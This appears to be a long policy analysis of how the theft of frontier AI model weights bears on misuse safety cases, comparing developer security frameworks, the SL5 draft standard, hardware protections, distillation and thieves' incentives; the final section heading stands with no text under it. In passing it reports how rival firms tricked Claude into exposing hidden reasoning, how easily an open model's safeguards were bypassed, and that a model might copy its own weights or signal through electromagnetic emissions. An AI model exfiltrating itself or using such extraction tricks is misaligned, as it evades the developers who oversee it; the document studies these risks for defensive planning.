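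The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own, because developers with weaker protections might overtake it. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known weapons, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that neither its products nor theft of its weights would make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

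Such an argument will probably require precautions against "opportunistic theft". The phrase suggests a thief who takes advantage of an easy opening, such as an infected program on an employee's laptop, rather than one who plans a long operation against the company. Anthropic's example of such a precaution is central control over third-party applications and software updates. In its February report, Anthropic judged that it met this recommendation.

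However, precautions against opportunistic thieves do not fully support the claim about small teams. A small team could obtain weights it could never steal itself if an intelligence service stole them and its copy later leaked. The developer therefore also needs an argument about what more capable thieves would do with the weights.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, recommends much stronger security, roughly RAND's SL4, once models can either replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons or automate the work of top research teams. For models that can automate this research, it also recommends that the developer address two threats ASL-3 leaves out, by showing that theft by leading states would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely and that even the developer's own chief executive could not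 misuse the model. But in its own plan for the new-weapons threshold, Anthropic promises only protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, gives a mixed assessment of the policy change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not keep in practice, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

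Anthropic has also changed its reason for leaving out the strongest attackers. In 2025 it said that testing should confirm the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. In February 2026 it said that defending against them required more security than it had achieved. By August, according to rud.is, it was saying that no leading developer meets that bar. The 2025 reason works as part of a safety case because it is a claim that this kind of theft would add little risk. The later reasons explain why the company cannot prevent such a theft, but they do not address how much harm would follow.

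### Adding theft to a misuse safety case

None of these documents has a formula for combining theft with other threats. The example safety case by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) could include one in its estimate of how far the safeguards hold novices back, which assumes that every novice has to go through the developer's servers.

A theft branch would enter just after that estimate. Let s be the chance that a novice can get hold of a stolen copy without safeguards. With p_post(t) and p_pre(t) again standing for the novice's chance of success with and without the safeguards, the overall chance is

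p(t) = (1 − s) × p_post(t) + s × p_pre(t).

Suppose the safeguards cut a novice's chance of success to a tenth of the unprotected figure. If s is 5 percent, the overall chance is 0.95 × 10% + 5% = 14.5 percent of the unprotected figure, which is 45 percent higher than in the original calculation. Doubling the strength of the safeguards, so that they cut the chance to a twentieth, lowers the total only to 9.75 percent. However strong the safeguards are, the total never falls below s × p_pre(t), or 5 percent of the unprotected figure.

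A developer can therefore reasonably rely on refusal training and classifiers while s is very small, but it needs evidence about s. The red team in the example provides no such evidence, because it tests how hard the safeguards are to evade without testing the security of the weights.

The developer would have to update s as well. The 2025 example includes continuous monitoring, so the risk estimate rises when someone finds a new jailbreak. A credible report of stolen weights should raise it too, and fixing the security hole should not lower it again.

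### The thieves left out

Critics object that Anthropic has excluded the most likely thieves, states and sophisticated insiders, from its estimate. Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, regardless of skill. The definition therefore covers a researcher with a grievance and no experience of espionage whose job involves the weights, but not a skilled hacker in the sales department, who counts as a basic insider. Until May 2025, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so the change excluded a much larger group.

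It is also unclear whether cloud companies' staff count as insiders. Anthropic serves its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and some people at those companies may be able to reach the machines that run them. If they count as insiders with access, the ASL-3 standard does not cover them. The cloud companies could instead be outside partners, which Anthropic requires to have equivalent security, including protection against their own insiders. Critics argue that hundreds of people outside Anthropic may have the opportunity and a motive to steal the weights, since some cloud companies also develop competing models. A safety case should settle this by naming these people in one branch or another.

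The main reply about states is that a stolen model would add little to their ability to cause the harms at issue, since a government that wants a biological weapon can already hire biologists. This is a reasonable argument about a state's own use of the model, but it does not cover other people who would get a leaked copy.

The risk from each kind of thief is roughly T × (D + S × N), where T is the chance that they steal the weights, D is the added chance of a catastrophe from their own use, and S is the chance that their copy spreads widely. N is the added chance of a catastrophe once an unprotected copy is widely available. The figures below are invented for illustration, with N at 2 percent.

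| Thief | Steals the weights (T) | Catastrophe from own use (D) | Copy spreads (S) | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 1% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.011% |
| Insider with access | 3% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.033% |
| Foreign state | 20% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.040% |

The total is 0.084 percent, and 87 percent of it comes from the two kinds of thief outside the ASL-3 standard. If states gain nothing from the model, D is zero for them and their contribution falls from 0.040 to 0.020 percent. The remaining risk exists because a state's copy might leak, and it is still nearly twice the criminals' contribution. If D for states is 1 percent instead, states alone add 0.22 percent, more than double the example threshold of 0.1 percent.

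The claim that states gain little has become harder to defend. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not help well-resourced groups make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In June, it wrote that Mythos 5, which has the same weights as the publicly available Fable 5, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" when it has no safeguards.

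In May, Anthropic narrowed the threshold that triggers the recommendation for SL4 security. Under the February policy, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Now a model reaches it only if it can stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, so a model can give well-resourced attackers significant help without triggering the recommendation. There may be good reasons for the narrower definition, but a safety case that leaves out theft by states needs to show that states would gain little from the weights, and a model below the new threshold might still help them a lot.

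States may also want a model for other purposes. An intelligence service might steal one mainly to find weaknesses in other countries' computer systems, and the fact that it already employs good biologists would not make that less worrying. Anthropic's reports have no separate category for cyberattacks, which the blogger thezvi calls odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*, but rud.is finds that cyber capability was the main cause of change in the August report.

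### How far to trust a developer's estimates

The branch approach also depends on the developer knowing the state of its own defences. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off, as The Next Web put it. The filters were off from May 2025 to April 2026, including when the company published its February report. According to rud.is, only outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 workers involved, and the setting that disabled the classifiers also stopped the company from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic reviewed the saved chats and found no evidence of worrying misuse, but it retroactively raised its risk rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low".

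The February estimate was therefore wrong about a safeguard that Anthropic controlled and considered central. The company could switch the classifiers back on and read old chats to see what had happened. But if it made a similar mistake about the security of its weights, it might have no record of the theft and no way to get the copy back. An outside review could catch some such errors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects much of the company's board, can request one, but thezvi notes that it did not for the August report.

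## The case for security strong enough to rule theft out

A developer can also try to make theft so difficult that its safety case can assume the weights are secure. More capable models attract more capable thieves, so security has to increase with a model's capabilities. A model that could help an amateur make a known poison might need protection against criminals, while one that could do AI research by itself would need protection against governments.

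If security prevents theft, refusal training and server-side safeguards keep working, and the developer can leave useful but risky knowledge in the model. The whole safety case then depends on the claim that nobody will steal the weights, so the developer needs very strong evidence for that claim.

### How Google matches security to capability

The clearest example of this approach is Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the policy for Google DeepMind's models. The current version, 3.1 (April 2026), defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and recommends a minimum security level for each. Google takes the goals of these security levels from RAND's scale but does not adopt RAND's lists of concrete measures.

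| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | A leak could be very damaging, but these people are unlikely to be highly capable thieves |
| Give substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks | 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defences and social adaptation could limit the harm |
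| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | The harm would come more slowly, and society could defend itself |
| Speed up AI progress well beyond its historical rate | 3 | A thief could use it to build stronger models, but much of the speed-up comes from the systems around the model |
| Replace any Google team working on AI capabilities, at similar cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far more dangerous capabilities |

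Level 2+ starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government, such as background checks and a 24-hour incident response team. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the level, which is new in version 3.1, as a higher bar for misuse risks and an improvement.

The weapons threshold and the automated research threshold are so far apart because Google considers who would benefit from a stolen copy. The people who would gain most from help with a weapon probably can't break into Google. The actors who would gain most from an automated AI researcher are those with large data centres, in practice states and big companies, and some states are also the most capable of stealing the weights.

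The reasoning about weapons has the same weakness as Anthropic's, because amateurs could use a copy that a more capable thief had leaked. The reasoning about automated research is stronger, because a thief could use a model that can automate research to produce other models, so any limits on what the stolen model could do would soon stop mattering.

When a model reaches a critical level, Google writes a safety case for the safeguards on the deployed model. Security is a separate condition that applies even during development. This lets the safety case rely on security, but Google can accept a lower security level than it recommends. It may do so if it judges its security adequate, for instance because other companies protect similar models no better, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. A safety case should therefore state the security level the company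 has actually reached.

### What OpenAI, the EU and California require

Google's policy recommends a security outcome, while OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, lists measures. These include encrypting the weights in storage and in transit, requiring several people to approve access, limiting how fast staff can query unreleased models, and screening employees and contractors. OpenAI also has outside audits and certificates for general information security. The framework doesn't specify a security level or the class of attacker the measures should stop, and it doesn't link the security of the weights to its tiers of dangerous capability. OpenAI has a separate Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law.

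OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, is mainly about model misbehavior and misuse by users. It describes how OpenAI contains models during research, tests their alignment before staff use them, and guards against misuse after release. After a research model gained limited internet access in September, the company paused its most advanced training until 1 October, and such training now runs without live internet access. That change also removes one way to steal weights. Neither this document nor OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, has a heading for weight theft. The September document says that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

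*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets its criteria. Under the Code, the risk from theft must be acceptable, and each company must write a "security goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. The Code also lists security measures, which a company may replace with others that achieve the same aim. It does not set a minimum on RAND's scale, and it exempts any model less capable than one people can already download.

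California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, mostly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that includes how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, but it chooses the level of protection itself. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that makes precise promises therefore takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A developer could therefore discover a theft that invalidates its safety case and have no duty under that definition to report it.

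None of these rules justifies assuming in a safety case that theft will not happen. The EU security goal comes closest because it requires a company to specify which attackers its defences are meant to stop. A safety case could then rely on security against those attackers and address other attackers separately.

### What SL5 would involve

The most detailed plan for stopping the strongest attackers is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) of the SL5 Task Force. The task force is a non-profit group whose technical members include security engineers from leading AI companies. Version 0.1 covers only the parts that take years to prepare. The draft is mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research, at which point using its best model internally may be worth more than selling access to it.

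The whole research network would have no connection to the outside world. Inside it, the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", smaller isolated networks that each occupy a single site. Only tested and cryptographically signed code could run in an enclave, and researchers could not write and run code there interactively. Hardware would cap how fast data can leave, so copying the weights would take too long even if every other defence failed. Staff would carry encrypted disks to move larger amounts of data between enclaves.

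The buildings would follow the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold secret material. Entrances would have two interlocking doors so that nobody could follow a colleague in, and wireless devices would be banned. Shielding would block electromagnetic signals, which spies can use to reconstruct what a computer is doing. The racks that process the weights would have their own shielding, partly because an advanced model might learn to send messages by varying those signals. Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels could enter without an escort, and they would always have to enter in pairs. The company would screen them again every 13 months.

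Three of these preparations have long lead times.

- **Buildings.** It is hard to add shielding and secure cabling to a finished data centre.
- **Chips.** The AI chips must encrypt the data that passes between them and block the host computer from reading their memory. Designers have to include these features before manufacturing begins.
- **People.** A company needs a vetting programme modelled on government clearances, without access to government records.

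The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The six-month target is for companies that have already finished the slow work.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge in their draft that they do not know whether a private company can vet people well enough, or whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand attack by a state. They also note that California privacy law may restrict how closely a company can monitor its staff. The draft lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and they ask whether this gives as much assurance as government accreditation. Anyone citing SL5 in a safety case would first have to resolve these questions.

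The design also rules out public use, because no part of the network is accessible from outside. A company selling access to its best model over the internet cannot keep that model in such a network, so a safety case for a public product could not rely on this version of SL5.

### Hardware that keeps the weights inside

*AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, describes two ways to protect the weights while a model is running, when a chip has to decrypt them. One is confidential computing, in which the processor isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine. Chip makers and cloud companies already sell it, but it depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. Thiergart and colleagues add that the commercial versions are not designed to withstand physical attacks on the chip.

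The more ambitious way is a "secure weight module", a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the calculation inside. It takes in requests and returns answers, but has no command for reading out the weights. In the proposed design, the device writes the weights once into a dedicated memory, and fixed pathways keep them away from the area for inputs and answers. A separate monitor checks that the chip performs only valid operations, and the device detects attempts to open it. It resembles the hardware security modules that companies use to protect cryptographic keys, but it would have to contain something like a full AI chip.

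Nobody has built such a module yet. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against the strongest states will take between 18 months and four years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years from production. One difficulty is that AI chips run much hotter than ordinary hardware, so an enclosure has to let the heat out without creating an opening for an attacker (*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, 2025). A less demanding option is an enclosure that shows whether someone has opened it, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that data centres could have within one to three years. That would help a developer notice a theft but would not prevent it.

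Even a perfect module would leave two gaps. The proposed module mainly runs finished models, so the developer would still have to protect the weights on other machines during training. An attacker could also use the model's answers to train an imitation. *AI Security Priorities* calls this second gap an open problem and suggests giving less detailed answers, adding noise to them, or watching for suspicious patterns of questions. A safety case could therefore cite the module as evidence that the weights won't be copied from it, but would need a separate argument about imitation.

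### The cost to research

Neither Google nor the SL5 Task Force estimates how much strong security would slow research, but the draft standard shows where the delays would come from. Engineers would have to test and sign every program before it accessed the weights. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, because the sites could exchange large files only on disks. As one speculative workaround, the draft suggests that sites could use disks to synchronise their training once a day.

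The cap on outgoing data could be especially restrictive. An automated researcher would run inside the enclave, but its experiments would run outside, so its instructions and code would have to cross the boundary. Suppose that the weights take up two terabytes and the developer wants copying them to take at least two years. The cap is then about 32 kilobytes per second. At four bytes of text per token, this allows around 8,000 tokens per second, or 160 AI agents that each write 50 tokens per second. A company with an automated research lab might want many thousands. (These figures are illustrative, and the draft sets no specific cap.)

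Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's step-by-step reasoning from its answers before sending them out, or sending only short plans for weaker models to carry out. Compressing the text would help too, although a thief could also compress the weights. The draft acknowledges that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must be sent.

These costs explain why Google recommends such different levels. It accepts "substantial innovation costs" only for a model that can fully automate AI research. For a model that can help with cyberattacks, it concludes that stronger security is probably not warranted, even though states may want the model. This may be a reasonable trade-off, but a safety case for such a model then cannot rule out theft by a state.

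### Acting alone

A company that pays for strong security may fall behind competitors that don't, and society gains little if a thief can take a similar model from one of them. Google makes this point repeatedly, and says its recommended security levels will have limited value to society unless the whole field adopts them.

Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is about 27 percent. If one company lowers its own risk to 1 percent, that chance falls only to 20 percent, and it falls less if the thieves turn to the other two. If all three companies do the same, it falls to 3 percent.

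High security still improves a safety case for one company's model, because the case concerns the harm that this model causes. The chance that the company's weights are stolen has fallen by nine tenths, whatever other companies do. The objection is therefore much stronger against high security as a complete public policy than against its use in a safety case. It also explains why a company might hesitate to pay for that security.

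Judging a company's security against its competitors' makes the problem worse, because no company has to improve if each may settle for what the others do. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards collectively. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent and the best was 34 percent. The scores cover written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do, and some of the frameworks have changed since.

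Governments could impose the same requirements on all companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies tell the government how they protect their weights, with rules that become stricter as models improve. According to the paper, companies would probably need help from intelligence and security agencies to meet the strictest rules. Such help could also address the vetting problem, because a government can check records that a private employer cannot.

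### The years before the security exists

Dangerous models may arrive before adequate defences. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a January 2026 statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be only one or two years from building its successors by itself. Their draft aims for SL5 in 2028 or 2029. If these dates hold, companies could have automated researchers for a year or more without SL5. Google recommends only SL4 for such a model, but OpenAI and Anthropic are currently below even that level.

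Thieves can steal unreleased models too, so the consistent response would be to postpone training until the security is ready. A developer that trains the model anyway can either remove the dangerous ability in a way that thieves could not reverse or include theft in its risk estimate. Plans for better security do not justify relying on refusal training in the meantime, because someone who steals the weights in 2027 will still have them in 2029.

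Google's policy does not require a postponement, because the company can decide that a lower level is adequate. OpenAI's September pause shows that a leading company can stop for a security problem. But that pause lasted less than two weeks, and new buildings and chips would take years.

### Whether delay is enough

Sceptics argue that no defence can protect a file in daily use from a top state. The weights have to be decrypted somewhere, people have to maintain the machines, and the attacker can spend years looking for one mistake. Even RAND's definition of SL5 stops short of certainty, and it would be hard to show that an SL5 system works. According to *AI Security Priorities*, no commercial red team can fully imitate a highly resourced state, so a company that passed every test it could buy would still lack direct evidence. The paper recommends tests by government teams that draw on real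 intelligence. (Some of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and could profit from stricter standards.)

Defenders of strong security reply that it only has to make theft slow and expensive. Even the leading states can run a limited number of top-priority operations, and a theft does less damage once similar models are widely available. Suppose that a persistent attacker has a constant chance of success and would need T years on average. The chance of a theft within L years is then

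P = 1 − e^(−L/T).

In the earlier worked example, theft made up half of the total risk when its probability was 4.8 percent. To keep the probability that low, security would have to hold for the following average times.

| How long the model stays dangerous to lose | Average time the security must hold |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 5 years |
| 1 year | 20 years |
| 3 years | 61 years |

Delaying theft therefore works well for a model that others will soon match, but much less well for one that will stay ahead for years. A developer that relies on delay has to estimate both how good its security is and how long the model's lead will last.

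The argument about expense is strongest for models that states want only moderately and weakest for an automated AI researcher, which could justify one of a state's top-priority operations. Governments could also discourage theft in other ways, such as threatening to retaliate. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked a national strategy to deter such theft first, confidential computing fourth, and the secure weight module eighth.

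## The case that theft would add little harm

A theft matters only if it lets somebody do something they otherwise couldn't. Sceptics give three reasons to doubt that it would. People can soon download an open-weight model that is about as good. Rivals can already copy much of a model's ability through its public interface. The thieves most able to take weights have reasons to keep them secret, and they need computing power to use them. If the sceptics are right, a developer can admit that theft is likely and still rely on refusal training, because a thief who removes that training gains little. Keeping dangerous abilities out of the weights would then make the model less useful and prevent little harm.

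### Open models a few months behind

For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

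The gap between open and closed models is wider for cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months in October. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai outside China), scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older open models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

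Such figures depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. The difference may arise because developers of open models tune them to the public tests. A safety case that relies on a short gap should therefore use private tests of the specific harm it addresses.

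Evidence on biology is scarcer. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind two leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks and refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks it received.

Some people conclude that it is too late to keep these abilities from attackers. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes this view of hacking abilities and attributes it to the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as well.

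The case for assuming theft would be much weaker if an equally capable open model appeared soon after the developer's own. In the earlier worked example, a 10 percent yearly chance of theft added up to 27 percent over three years. The chance of theft before the open model appears is only 2.6 percent if that takes three months, and 5.1 percent if it takes six. A developer could then limit the assumption of theft to the period before the open model appears. The argument that theft would add little harm gets stronger as the model ages, whereas an inability argument weakens as people find new ways to use the model.

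### What a lead of a few months is worth

However, the months before an open model catches up may be the most dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. A thief who took the weights that April could have looked for the same flaws before anyone fixed them.

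Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3, released in August, the first open model with abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. But GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index in October, so by that measure a thief's lead over open models would have lasted at least six months.

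Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that this lead would have mattered so much. Lambert argued in the autumn that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos, attacks would have increased but not caused the mass disruption that some people predicted. As evidence, Lambert pointed out that little had visibly changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by the argument but is no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for the outcome.

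Lambert is right that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To exploit a browser flaw, for example, an attacker must also get people to visit a malicious site. But what happened after August is weak evidence about a theft in April, because defenders had used the months between to find and fix flaws. The fair comparison is with a case where attackers and defenders got the model on the same day.

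The argument that theft would add little harm is even weaker for unreleased models. Raschka counts the gap between closed and open models from the day a closed model became publicly available, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company uses a model internally for three months before release, and an open equivalent appears three months after release, someone who steals the model on the first day of internal use has a six-month lead. A model that the company never releases may have no public equal for much longer.

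### How rivals copy a model through its interface

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model (the teacher) many questions and tasks, then trains its own model (the student) to produce similar answers. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights. AI companies often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but most forbid outsiders to build competing models this way.

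The most useful material is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which companies hide or summarise. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes how Chinese companies obtained it. Alibaba got Claude to write its reasoning into the visible answer by adding a fixed instruction to each request. Claude's answers also contain a coded reference to the hidden reasoning. In a replay attack, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved this reference and got Claude to turn it back into text in a new session.

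Anthropic attributes distillation campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five. The daily averages in the table follow from those totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
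| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign ran to nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published the same month, makes similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to the advisory, these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies consider distillation the core of the companies' AI strategy and say it makes development much faster and cheaper. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies are neutral, since Anthropic competes with these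 companies and the agencies want to protect an American lead, but the scale they report makes it hard to dismiss distillation as a minor route to American models' capabilities.

Sceptics argue that a company that can copy a model this way has little reason to risk a break-in. If it publishes the student's weights, the copied abilities reach everyone. Anthropic's research supports part of this argument. It found that a distilled model can help people gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects, because the student picks up the teacher's general reasoning without its safeguards.

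### What distillation leaves behind

A model trained by distillation learns only from the outputs of the model it copies. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best publicly available model, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu gave up on Fable and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because its staff judged that those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use.

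A thief would not face these obstacles. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same weights, so someone who copied Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5, the restricted model. Fable 5's public interface gives only the answers that the safeguards let through.

Distillation also requires a capable student model, engineers and the computing power to train the model, so it can replace theft only for AI companies and the governments that back them. A criminal group cannot distil Claude, though it could download a student model that someone else had published. Even with distillation, the best open models were still months behind the best closed ones in late 2026.

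If a developer cites distillation to dismiss theft, its safety case needs a separate estimate of the risk from distillation. If rivals can copy dangerous abilities through the interface, those abilities will spread without the developer's refusal training whether or not anyone steals the weights. Better classifiers can reduce this risk, as Zhipu's failure with Fable suggests. Capability limits reduce it too, since a student model cannot learn dangerous knowledge from a teacher that lacks it. Unlike classifiers, they would also make stolen weights less dangerous.

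### What thieves would want with the weights

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty blog post, Banerjee considers the possible motives for theft and finds several of them weak. A thief who sold access to a stolen model would probably lose money, because a company like OpenAI has more hardware and lower costs, and could release a better model in response. A thief could learn the model's architecture from the weights but little else about how to build the next one, unless the developer trained the model on internal documents (a thief may also steal research secrets directly). Another government might pay more than $100 million for a copy, but Banerjee doubts that the weights are worth that much when open models are only a couple of months behind.

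Other motives for theft are stronger. An attacker could remove the safeguards and use the model for surveillance, bioterrorism or weapons development. Banerjee also sees decent value in stealing a model before its release, especially one that speeds up AI research. In the post's example, a model that makes research five times faster could let a country that was behind overtake the leader. Hackers who believe AI should be free to everyone might publish the weights. Finally, a model with goals of its own might steal itself by copying its weights to computers that nobody monitors.

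Banerjee thinks states would be unlikely to publish the weights they stole. Publishing them would reveal the theft and could do serious diplomatic damage. The developer could prove the model was its own, for example by training it in advance to respond in a special way to a secret passphrase. States therefore have a reason to keep their copies private, which supports the sceptics' argument about misuse by small groups. However, the weights may not stay private, because someone else can steal them from the state.

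### The hardware a thief would need

The computing power needed depends mostly on how many people will use the model. According to the investor Tunguz, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (learned numbers). Stored at one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes. A thief with a model of this size would need 15 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights. In practice that means two eight-chip servers, which leaves some memory for users' conversations.

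For a rough estimate, assume that such a pair of servers produces 10,000 tokens per second, that each user or AI agent receives 50 tokens per second, and that a chip rents for $4 an hour.

| Users or agents at the same time | Chips | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 | 16 | $1,500 |
| 10,000 | 800 | $77,000 |
| 1 million | 80,000 | $7.7 million |

The real figures could easily be several times higher or lower, but the contrast between the rows would remain. Nearly every thief would be unable to run a public service as large as those of the leading companies, but running a private copy is feasible. The 2025 example safety case sets a $30,000 limit for novices. Half of that would rent the two servers for about 230 hours, far longer than the model would take to produce the dozens of answers Anthropic expects a non-expert to need. The technical skill required to set up the model would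 probably be a bigger obstacle than the rent.

Hacking can be cheap too. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser through flaws that its maker had fixed in public code but not yet in users' copies. The model produced a working attack for about $1,000 of computing.

Computing power limits a state mainly when it wants to automate AI research, which takes chips to run both the experiments and the automated researchers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. China would get less from a stolen research model than its American developer does, but a tenth of the world's supply is far more than the 800 chips in the middle row.

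### Where theft would change the outcome

The table below applies these arguments to each kind of thief. It assumes that open models are a few months behind the stolen one. "The lead" means the time until an open model catches up. The entries are judgements, since nobody has observed such a theft.

| Thief | Biological attack by a small group | Cyberattack | Military use | Faster AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
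| State | Only if its copy escapes | Yes, during the lead | Yes, during the lead | Yes, most of all with an unreleased model |
| Rival company | Only if it publishes the model | Probably not | Only through its government | Yes, but distillation already gives it part of the benefit |
| Criminal group | Yes, if it wants a weapon or sells copies | Yes, during the lead | No | No, because it lacks the computing power |
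| Leaker | Yes, until an open model offers the same help | Yes, during the lead, though defenders benefit too | Yes, for countries without a comparable model | Yes, for anyone with large data centres |

The sceptics are most convincing about a rival company that steals a model already on sale, and least convincing about a leaker. A leaker has no reason to keep the theft secret and needs no computing power, because the people who download the model use their own. Leakers may include the insiders whom Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover.

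The last column also shows a weakness in measuring harm by the length of the lead. A thief that used a stolen model to do research five times faster for six months would complete 30 months' worth of research. That would put it two years ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and it would keep that progress after an open model caught up. This assumes that the thief has enough chips to get the full speed-up, which is doubtful, but even doubling its research speed would put it six months ahead.

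Stealing a model while it is ahead of open models may only bring a biological attack forward, because an open model would soon make the same attack possible. But if the open model's developer filters dangerous knowledge out of its training data, no open model will offer the same help, however well it scores on general tests. Theft of the unfiltered model then gives attackers help they would otherwise lack for years. A developer therefore cannot use the general lag of three months as its baseline for biology.

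### When every developer points to the others

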